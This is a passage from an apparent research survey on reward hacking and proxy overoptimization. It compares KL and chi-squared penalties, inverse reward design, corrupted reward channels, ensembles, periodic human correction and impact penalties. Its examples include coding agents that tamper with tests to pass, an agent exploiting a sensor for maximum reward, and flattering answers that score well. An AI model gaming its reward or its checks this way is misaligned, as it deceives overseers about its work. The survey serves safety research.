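State frequencies are harder to calculate than action probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its output to estimate the density ratio. They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' simulated tasks (traffic, COVID restrictions and glucose control), a small grid world and RLHF. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For RLHF, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

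The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Each penalty has whichever strength worked best.

| | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
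| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |
| Training on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. In glucose control, the largest improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13, and the standard deviation of the KL runs was 0.27. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence for comparing states than for replacing KL.

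The results also make all the methods look better than they are, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength by looking at true reward, which designers usually can't do. Their theory does suggest a value for the chi-squared penalty, and in the experiments chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

### When the data can't tell two answers apart

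A proxy can also be wrong because nobody has judged the answers it is scoring. Overoptimization could then come from a lack of information or from algorithms that misuse the information they have. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the algorithm is at least part of the cause.

The argument again relies on the chi-squared divergence. If a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is $e$, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. A chi-squared penalty is therefore another form of pessimism, because it restrains the policy more as the reward model's possible error grows.

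In their example, the reference policy gives an acceptable answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. One of these is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining answers. For large $n$, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and a reward model could then easily mix them up.

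The table shows what the best penalized policies do if that happens with 1,000 comparisons. It uses a plain chi-squared penalty.

| β | KL: acceptable answer | KL: worthless answer scored 1 | Chi-squared: acceptable answer | Chi-squared: worthless answer scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 0.125 | 93% | 5% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

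Both policies use the same wrong reward model, but the chi-squared penalty works over a far wider range of β. When rewards run from 0 to $R$, the KL penalty can allow density ratios as high as about $e^{R/\beta}$. The chi-squared penalty limits them to $1 + R/(2\beta)$, so halving β at most doubles the limit. A KL penalty still does fairly well here if the designers happen to choose a β near 0.15. Huang and colleagues construct a harder example in which no value of β makes the KL penalty work well.

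Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of DPO. It adds the density ratio to the logarithm of that ratio in the formula for an answer's implied reward. A high implied reward then requires only a moderately large ratio, whereas DPO would need a far larger one.

Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons the method needs grows in proportion to the average density ratio of the policy to be matched. That ratio is 2 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives half the time. If the reference policy gives the answer once in a thousand times, the ratio is 1,000, so the method needs about 500 times as much data. DPO's data requirement can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even if the designers only want to match a well-covered one.

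The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula based on differences in reward, and that the model can represent the best penalized policy. The best β depends on quantities that designers don't know, but a rule that uses only known quantities still gives a guarantee, though a somewhat weaker one.

### Penalties without training

Best-of-n sampling looks much less cautious by chi-squared divergence than by KL divergence. Its chi-squared divergence is about $n/2$, so for the best of 60,000 answers it is about 30,000, while the KL divergence is only 10 nats.

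*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can be suboptimal in general, and develops methods that use a form of rejection sampling to sample approximately from a penalized policy instead. In basic rejection sampling, the system draws an answer from the reference policy and computes its density ratio, which is its probability under the penalized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The system keeps the answer with a probability equal to this ratio divided by the largest such ratio, and otherwise draws again. The average number of draws needed equals the largest ratio.

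The choice of penalty therefore affects how practical this is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, a chi-squared penalty requires at most 11 draws on average, while a KL penalty could require hundreds of millions. Drawing more answers also makes the sampling more accurate without changing the target policy, whereas in best-of-n it makes the optimization stronger.

The method needs only samples from the reference policy and their scores, so it works without retraining the model.

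### What the guarantee costs

All of these guarantees weaken as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which limits how much designers can gain. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, a policy can raise average true reward by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. A designer who keeps the $\chi^2$ divergence below 4 can therefore gain no more than two standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy.

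Like a quantilizer's cap, a chi-squared penalty restricts a brilliant answer as much as an equally rare terrible one. To always give an answer that the reference policy writes once in a billion times, a system needs a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. If this raised the proxy by five standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward would be positive only if the correlation between proxy and true reward were within about one part in 80 million of perfect. Such penalties are therefore most useful when the reference policy is already capable and occasionally does what the designers want.

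In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the amount of improvement lost to the chi-squared penalty on states and actions varied widely between tasks. Training with the penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the COVID task.

The guarantee sometimes allows no improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where another policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and true reward, but their lower bound on improvement is never positive. A system that maximized this bound could do no better than keep the reference policy, which is safe but makes the optimization pointless.

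The chi-squared guarantee also needs rewards with finite variance. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^{1.5}$, the variance is infinite. The construction from the heavy-tail theorem then works against a chi-squared penalty too, because the divergence shrinks towards zero as the targeted scores get higher and rarer.

### Training without the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a KL penalty as standard practice in RLHF. Several more recent recipes for training models on maths and code have dropped the penalty and replaced the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer or runs tests.

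A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, but a rule that compares an answer with the correct one works equally well on unfamiliar text. With such a rule, a penalty on distance from trusted behaviour has less to protect against but still holds back improvement. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiments, a KL penalty helped the smaller model when a language model scored its answers, but hurt it when a rule did.

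A rule can still leave something out. Qiu and colleagues' conciseness reward was a simple rule, and models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited it when the KL penalty was absent or very weak. Coding agents that modify their tests also exploit a rule. A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so it can't have the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues warn about, but an agent that tampers with the tests gets the same full score as one that solves the problem.

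A weak KL penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent tampering either. With a reward of 1 for passing and β at 0.05, a form of tampering can become hundreds of millions of times more likely than under the reference policy if honest solutions are even rarer than the tampering. If the reference policy already solves the problem honestly some of the time, the penalty favours honest solutions, because they score the same as tampering and were more common to begin with.

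## An optimizer that knows its objective is incomplete

A distance penalty discourages every departure from trusted behaviour, even those that affect nothing the designers care about. An agent that has some idea of what its proxy leaves out can be more selective about which departures it avoids. How well this works depends on whether the agent knows only that something is missing, or also what might be missing and how much it matters.

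### Averages and worst cases

In the two-attribute example, the designers want a high $s_1+s_2$, the proxy is $s_1$, and complete optimization lowers true utility without limit. Suppose the agent suspects the omission. It gives probability $p$ to the designers wanting $s_1+s_2$ and probability $1-p$ to their wanting only $s_1$. To maximize expected utility, it then maximizes

$$p\,(s_1+s_2) + (1-p)\,s_1 = s_1 + p\,s_2$$

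This is the earlier case of a proxy that overweights $s_1$, here by a factor of $1/p$, so true utility ends at $\ln\left(4p/(1+p)^2\right)$.

| Probability $p$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −1.70 | −1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | −3.92 | −3.2 |
| 0 | approaches 0.693 | falls without limit | falls without limit |

Even a 1% suspicion makes the loss finite. But the agent leaves the designers better off than their starting point of −0.51 only if $p$ is above about 0.23.

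If an agent knows that the proxy omits $s_2$ but not whether people want more or less of it, averaging over the possible objectives doesn't help. When the agent gives equal probability to $s_1+s_2$ and $s_1-s_2$, the average is $s_1$, the original proxy.

A worst-case planner picks the state whose lowest utility under any of its hypotheses is highest, without using probabilities. If the hypotheses are $s_1$ and $s_1+s_2$, the lower of the two is $s_1$ when $s_2$ is positive and $s_1+s_2$ when $s_2$ is negative. Raising $s_2$ above zero uses up budget and so lowers $s_1$, while lowering it below zero reduces the sum. The planner therefore stops at (0, 0), which is the best state for the designers.

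The planner stopped there partly by luck. Writing the second hypothesis as $s_1+s_2+5$ leaves its ranking of states unchanged, but it now gives the lower utility of the two only when $s_2$ is below −5. The planner therefore lets $s_2$ fall to −5, and true utility ends at −4.31. Adding a constant makes no difference to an agent that averages over hypotheses, but a worst-case planner needs a common reference point for them.

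One solution is to score each state by how much it improves on the starting state. Staying put then scores zero under every hypothesis, so the option with the best worst case can't score below zero under any of them. If the true utility is one of the hypotheses, the planner can't leave the designers worse off than they started. In the example, the planner goes to (0, 0) again, wherever we put the zero point.

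That guarantee holds only if the hypotheses include the omitted attribute. Suppose the designers also want a third attribute, $s_3$, which competes for the same budget and appears in neither hypothesis. Lowering $s_3$ frees budget that the agent can use to raise utility under both hypotheses, so it lowers $s_3$ as far as it can. The argument behind the theorem on complete optimization now applies to the whole set of hypotheses, as it did to the single proxy.

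### Treating the proxy as evidence

The agent therefore needs a good source of hypotheses. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives them from the proxy, based on what the designer could have meant by it in the environments she had in mind.

In one example, Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt paths and grass, so her proxy rewards reaching the target quickly and penalizes crossing grass. The robot later encounters lava. There was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so a proxy with a huge lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore can't infer from her choice of proxy whether lava is acceptable.

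The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy's weights, $w^*$ the true weights, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a route $\xi$, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

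where the average is over the routes that a robot following the proxy would take in the training environment. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the robot initially gives lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equal probability. All three fit Alice's choice equally well, so each keeps its probability of one third. The robot must choose between a route over one square of lava and a detour that loses 2 more points. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives over the lava, just as it would if it took the proxy literally. A worst-case planner compares a possible loss of 10 with a certain loss of 2 and takes the detour.

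Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, maximizing expected reward amounts to planning with the average weights and ignores how uncertain they are. In this example, the robot infers that the proxy is unreliable about lava, but it avoids lava only because its planning rule is cautious. A robot that expected unfamiliar terrain to be bad would avoid lava even if it planned with the average weights, but someone would have to supply that expectation.

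Exact inference is slow because the robot has to work out what it would have done under every proxy Alice might have written. One approximation is to work out what it would have done in training under the proxy she actually wrote, treat that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and infer the reward from them. The proxy then affects the inferred reward only through the behaviour it produces in training.

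Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test maps was lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a separate feature for lava, which never appears in training.
- Two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but in the test one classifies lava as grass and the other as the target.
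- The robot has no lava feature and sees 50 raw numbers for each square. The designer fits the proxy to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
- The designer trains a classifier on the familiar terrains and defines the proxy on its output.

A robot that took the proxy literally often drove into lava, and one that used inverse reward design did so less often. In the version with two sensors, the proxy could have relied on either sensor without changing behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The version with a classifier was much harder for every method. The classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target, so it has a fair chance of labelling some lava squares as targets.

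The details of the planning rule also mattered. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it over a whole route. The robot had only a limited sample of possible weights, and planning over a whole route required one sampled set of weights to contain the worst case for every terrain at once. The best reference point was the average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several of these planning rules as alternatives.

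The method requires a lot of information. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent must know which proxies the designer was choosing from and how a robot would act on each. It also needs a set of possible true rewards that includes something close to the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that identifies terrain by its red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of three colour values is unlikely to capture what the designer wants, so inference over such sums would probably not find it.

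Worst-case planning has a drawback even when the hypotheses are good. The robot would avoid a pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because both are unfamiliar.

### When it is right to back the likeliest objective

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that an agent with several possible objectives is sometimes right to pursue only the most likely one. He imagines a robot that is in a row of squares and doesn't know whether its designers want it in the left square or the right one.

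Suppose there are three squares and the robot has 100 turns after reaching either end. It gives 51% probability to "left" and 49% to "right". If it stays on the left, it earns 51 points on average. If it splits its time equally between the ends, it earns about 49.5, because crossing the centre wastes a turn.

Someone who wants the robot on the right, but doesn't yet know which objective it will find more likely, should also want it to pursue only the more likely one, even if the difference is just two percentage points. If each objective is equally likely to come out ahead, this gives the person an even chance of 100 points, or 50 on average. Splitting the time gives at most 50, minus whatever is lost while the robot is in the centre.

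The argument works because the two objectives compete for the same turns and are equally easy to pursue, so pursuing the most likely objective is the same as maximizing the probability-weighted sum. In general the two rules differ, and Armstrong recommends the weighted sum. In the two-attribute example with $p = 0.01$, maximizing the weighted sum leads to a true utility of −3.2, but an agent that pursued only the most likely objective would maximize $s_1$ and do unlimited harm.

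Diminishing returns also change the answer. If the value of time in the correct square is the square root of the number of turns, staying on the left is worth 0.51 × 10, or 5.1, while splitting the time is worth about 7.0. Armstrong finds that even very mildly diminishing returns make the robot keep going back to both squares.

The two-attribute agent's finite losses also depend on diminishing returns. Let $x_1 = e^{s_1}$ and $x_2 = e^{s_2}$ be the amounts spent on each attribute. The budget constraint is then $x_1+x_2 \le 2$, and true utility is $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, so the first units spent on an attribute are worth the most. With $p = 0.1$, the agent spends only about 9% of its budget on the second attribute, but this is enough to prevent the worst losses.

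Now suppose the agent considers the right attributes but assumes that value is linear in spending. It maximizes $x_1 + p\,x_2$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the second attribute mattering, so it spends nothing on that attribute for any $p$ below 1. Even at $p = 0.99$, true utility falls without limit. Knowing what is missing and how likely it is to matter doesn't help if the agent is wrong about how value depends on quantity.

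Armstrong thinks this explains much of the fear of Goodhart's law. People know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be much worse than the present one, but they reason about agents with objectives under which such trades are fair.

Armstrong adds two conditions for trusting the weighted sum. The hypotheses need comparable scales, because otherwise an objective with a probability of 1% and values a thousand times larger will dominate the rest. The ideal objective also has to be among the hypotheses, and its starting probability can't be unfairly low. It may be, because agents often consider simple hypotheses more likely, and human values are complicated. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, an attribute that takes ten extra bits to describe starts with a $p$ of about 0.001, and true utility in the example ends at −5.5. Armstrong thinks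 this second condition is probably the hardest to meet.

### When the evidence may be false

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy is a good guide in at least one known environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, drops that assumption. In each state, the agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score.

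The agent knows that the rewards it observes may be false, and it tries to maximize the true ones. But if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, this knowledge helps it little. Every policy's worst-case regret, measured against an agent that knows the true rewards, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

To see why, suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for $t$ steps. Every possible world has a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match, so the agent observes the same things and acts the same way in both. If it earns $G$ in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and least that any policy could earn in the first world. The agent's regret is $M-G$ there and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G-m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$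 or more.

This is the most general form of the problem of the agent that didn't know whether to raise or lower $s_2$. The robot can leave the shower and bake cakes, but it doesn't know whether the reward for cakes is the false one.

Some natural assumptions don't help a Bayesian agent much. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can move freely between states and stay in any of them, that high true rewards are common, and that at most two states are corrupt. They show that an agent that maximizes expected true reward can earn only $1/n$ per step when 1 was available, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. After seeing every state, the agent settles in the one it thinks best. But it would have observed the same things in a world where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless and the state that looked worst is worth 1.

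This is a worst case, and the agent still does as well as possible on average by its own beliefs. But the worst case may not be so rare, because in the paper's examples, such as the boat-racing game, the false rewards are where an optimizer would go.

Under the same assumptions, a quantilizing agent does much better. Here, it picks at random among all states with an observed reward above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses no more than about 0.06 reward per step. Everitt and colleagues also compared agents in a small grid world with one or more goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that maximizes observed reward, and its softmax version chooses more randomly. The table gives average true reward after a million steps.

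| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing agent (three thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The quantilizing agent's results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. Its advantage also depended on the number of good tiles. With only one good tile, its average was poor at the higher thresholds.

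Better evidence can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false reward. The agent could instead learn about each state from other states, for instance through stories or a careful human evaluation in the laboratory. If at most $q$ states give false information, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than $2q$ states, because a majority of the observations must be correct. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. The agent's average regret then shrinks to zero over time.

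Inferring the reward from a person's actions is a borderline case. The agent learns mainly about states close to its current one. If it always misperceives the person's actions in one state, it may wrongly conclude that the person wants to stay in that state.

### Pessimism about learned rewards

Designers of language models usually represent uncertainty about the objective with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. They then use the lowest of the models' scores, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

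An ensemble works well against errors its members don't share. If each of five models independently overrates a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time, all five do so only once in 100,000 times. But if the labelers' choices have taught all five that longer answers are better, padding an answer raises even the lowest of the five scores. The length error is then like $s_3$, the attribute that was missing from every hypothesis.

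Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble among other methods in their 2026 RLHF experiments, which used an 8-billion-parameter model for the true reward and a 70-million-parameter model for the proxy. The ensemble raised the proxy score the most, from −0.29 to −0.17, but raised true reward the least, from 15.97 to 16.12. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty reached a higher true reward, 16.51, with a lower proxy score, −0.23.

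Liu and colleagues' method, max-min, is a worst-case planner whose hypotheses are all the rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. The table compares it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the same five tasks as before. The last two columns show the worst case over these rewards, in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, Laidlaw | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw | Worst case, max-min |
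|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| COVID | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min has the better worst case in every row, often by a very large margin, but it scores lower in three of the five tasks on the true reward, the one the researchers had in mind. The true-reward comparison is tilted towards Laidlaw and colleagues' method, because its penalty strength was the one that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues chose their correlation setting by its worst-case result, which designers can calculate without knowing the true reward.

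The worst cases for max-min are all still negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. A perfect worst-case planner would never choose a policy with a negative worst case, because the reference policy scores zero under every hypothesis. Either training didn't find the best policy for the max-min objective, or errors in estimating density ratios distorted the results. Liu and colleagues stress how much depends on those estimates. When they trained the density-ratio network more thoroughly, Laidlaw and colleagues' method also improved in the worst case.

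A second version of max-min assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. This rules out far-fetched hypotheses, so the planner can be less cautious. In the COVID task it reached a true reward of −9.9, the best of any method. Its worst case over all weightings of the proxy's features was 0.65 above the reference policy. But true reward in that task also includes a political cost that the proxy omits. When Liu and colleagues added this feature to the hypotheses used for evaluation, the worst case fell to −0.17. In the traffic task, it likewise fell from 0.20 to −0.12 when the hypotheses used commute time instead of speed.

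The guarantee disappeared in both tasks once the hypotheses included what the proxy had left out, as in the example with $s_3$. The policies still did well on the true reward, which isn't the worst case.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement more directly. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and records how much human annotators disagree about the action's reward. The more the estimates differ or the annotators disagree, the less the reward counts. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds, and almost no safety violations even with 30% noise in the annotations.

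The method relies on people disagreeing where a proxy is wrong, but the annotators in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether real people do. Singha assumes that the average size of the proxy's error is limited by an increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. If this holds, a large error always comes with disagreement. But a flattering answer might please every annotator and get a high value from every estimate, so the agent would have no reason to discount it. Singha also proves that learning converges to a single solution, but not that the designers would want it.

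### A new optimizer or a new objective

An agent that averages over fixed hypotheses maximizes a single fixed objective. In the two-attribute example, this objective is $s_1 + p\,s_2$, which designers could have written themselves and given to an ordinary optimizer. The worst-case planner also maximizes a fixed objective, the lower of $s_1$ and $s_1+s_2$. Both agents optimize completely, and they do less harm than the original because their objectives are better.

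Liu and colleagues' result also shows little difference between uncertainty about the objective and a penalty. Their planner considers infinitely many possible rewards, but its worst-case formula amounts to the proxy's gain minus a distance penalty. An agent certain that this formula was its true objective would choose the same policies. They also cite a 2021 proof by Derman and colleagues that some common penalties in reinforcement learning are equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of rewards.

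The difference matters when the agent can learn. If new evidence shows that $s_2$ matters, an agent that is uncertain about its objective raises $p$ towards 1 and moves towards (0, 0). An agent whose objective is $s_1 + 0.01\,s_2$ stays where it is, because evidence about what the designers want doesn't change that formula. An uncertain agent that expects such evidence also has a reason to avoid lowering $s_2$ in ways that it can't reverse. But this too works only if $p$ starts above zero, since Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that the agent has ruled out or never considered.

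## Leaving other things unchanged and accepting correction

When an agent has never considered an attribute, people can still notice damage to it and step in. They can also try to prevent the damage by making the agent leave unchanged whatever its proxy doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse both remedies in the same model in which fully optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy does harm. They add assumptions about smoothness and diminishing returns, which the two-attribute example satisfies.

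### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

In the first remedy (Proposition 2), the robot may visit only states in which every unmentioned attribute keeps its starting value. The designers' proxy is true utility calculated with those attributes at those values. The proxy therefore equals true utility in every state the robot can visit, so even complete optimization is safe.

In the two-attribute example, the designers want a high $s_1+s_2$, the proxy is $s_1$ and the budget is $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}\le 2$. If the robot starts at (−1, −1), part of the budget is unused, so it can raise $s_1$ to 0.49 without changing $s_2$, and true utility rises from −2 to −0.51. But from the earlier starting point, (−1, 0.49), it can't do anything, because the whole budget is in use and raising $s_1$ would mean lowering $s_2$. A robot restricted in this way can only use spare resources or make trades among the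 attributes its proxy includes.

The robot also has to recognize the unmentioned attributes before it can hold them fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many attributes and nobody has a list of them.

### Correcting the proxy at intervals

In the second remedy, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Proposition 3 implies that designers who want to make the worst case as good as possible should switch the robot off immediately. The model does not specify how the robot raises its proxy, so before the first check it could raise $s_1$ by a tiny amount while lowering $s_2$ enormously.

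Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't change any attribute more than it needs to for a given proxy score. In the two-attribute example, an efficient robot lowers $s_2$ only as much as it must to raise $s_1$, so it moves along the edge of the feasible region.

The designers then have to decide which attributes to put in the proxy. They should choose the ones with the highest sensitivity (utility gained per unit of budget). In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is $e^{-s_i}$, which falls as the attribute rises.

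| State | Sensitivity of $s_1$ | Sensitivity of $s_2$ | True utility | Better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.49) | 2.7 | 0.6 | −0.51 | $s_1$ |
| (−0.5, 0.33) | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.17 | $s_1$ |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| (0.49, −1) | 0.6 | 2.7 | −0.51 | $s_2$ |

Under Theorem 3, any rise in the proxy also raises true utility if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and an efficient robot stays close enough to its starting state. At (−1, 0.49), moving 0.1 units of budget from $s_2$ to $s_1$ raises $s_1$ by 0.24 and lowers $s_2$ by only 0.06. The guarantee holds only near the starting state because the sensitivities change as the robot moves. Once the sensitivities become equal at (0, 0), the designers have to stop the robot or give it a new proxy.

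Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. At each check, the designers put the currently most sensitive attributes in the proxy. True utility keeps improving as long as the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next check, so its speed multiplied by the time between checks must stay below a limit.

The limit on how far the robot can travel between checks gets tighter as true utility improves. From (−1, 0.49), the robot can travel a straight-line distance of up to 2.1 before the designers are worse off than at the last check. From (−0.1, 0.09), it can travel only 0.27. A robot that covered a distance of 10 between checks would go from the original starting point to about (0.69, −9.4), and true utility would be −8.7 before anyone could react.

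The guarantee can also fail far from the best state. Suppose the designers want three attributes to have a high sum, within the budget $e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}\le 3$. If they use 0.5, 0.5 and 2 units of the budget, their sensitivities are 2, 2 and 0.5. When the proxy can include only one attribute, the first two are tied for inclusion. A robot told to raise the first might take resources from the second, which would lower true utility, even though taking them from the third would raise it.

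### Using both remedies together

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each check, the designers put the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best feasible state. In the three-attribute example, suppose that the robot optimizes each proxy completely before the next check:

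| Round | Budget used by each attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1.25, 0.5, 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875, 0.875, 1.25 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.06, 0.875, 1.06 | −0.01 |

The best state uses one unit for each attribute and has a true utility of zero. Each round is safe without early stopping because the proxy agrees with true utility in every state the robot may visit.

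However, the proof doesn't account for floors. Suppose the budget is split 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the third attribute is the least sensitive but already at its floor. The procedure pairs it with the first attribute and gets stuck because the robot can't take anything from the third, even though moving budget from the second attribute to the first would help. Designers can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute that is still above its floor.

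With both remedies, the designers don't have to write down their whole utility function. They need to know which attribute is worth most at the margin today, which is worth least, and how to trade one against the other. Similarly, in Marklund and colleagues' example with a million labels, designers had far less to specify if they could wait to see which outcomes were attainable.

### Penalising side effects nobody has listed

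An impact penalty is meant to protect unmentioned attributes without listing them. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing the world, with the change measured by a general formula. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separate the formula into two choices, a baseline state to compare the world with and a way of measuring the difference.

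Their measure, relative reachability, is based on which states the agent can still get to. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent is already at $y$ when it is in state $x$, lower if it needs many steps to get there, and 0 if it can never get there. If $s$ is the current state and $b$ is the baseline, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$:

$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(R(b;y)-R(s;y),\,0\bigr)$$

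In one test, an agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent is penalized for making states unreachable, and pushing the box into the corner makes many more of them unreachable, so it takes the longer route. A simpler penalty, which only measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state, fails this test. The agent can't return exactly to the baseline after either push, so both get the maximum penalty. For the same reason, this penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

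The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It gets no penalty for harm that would also follow from doing nothing |

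The tests were scored from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Relative reachability with the first baseline scored 0 in the sushi test, and its discounted version with the second scored 0 in the vase test, so a badly designed penalty did worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues favour the third baseline, which did well in both tests, but they describe a case where it would fail. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

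This baseline also misses delayed effects unless the agent forecasts them. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the agent has to compare what would happen over the following steps if it did nothing more.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures change by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

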